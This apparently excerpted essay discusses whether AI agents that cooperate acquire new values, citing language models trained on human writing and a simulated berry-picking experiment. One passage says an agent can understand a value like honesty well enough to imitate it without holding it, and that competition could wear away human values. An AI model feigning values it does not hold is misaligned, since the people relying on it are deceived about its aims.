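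Experiments with language models can't easily settle whether cooperating gives agents new values, because the models are trained on human writing. If a group of them started to write songs for one another, the idea could have come from that writing. The simulated berry-pickers avoid this problem because they learned from scratch, and they acquired a taboo but no art. But their world contained little except berries, so the result is very weak evidence. A better test would put agents trained without human text in a much richer world and give them time to develop their own pursuits.

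An agent can also understand a value without holding it. A con artist, for example, understands honesty well enough to imitate it. Models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of cruelty as well, and a developer's later training affects which parts of that writing a model acts on. Even a model that began with human values might lose them under competition, because time spent on music could put it at a disadvantage, just as time spent on festivals can for a people with dangerous neighbours.
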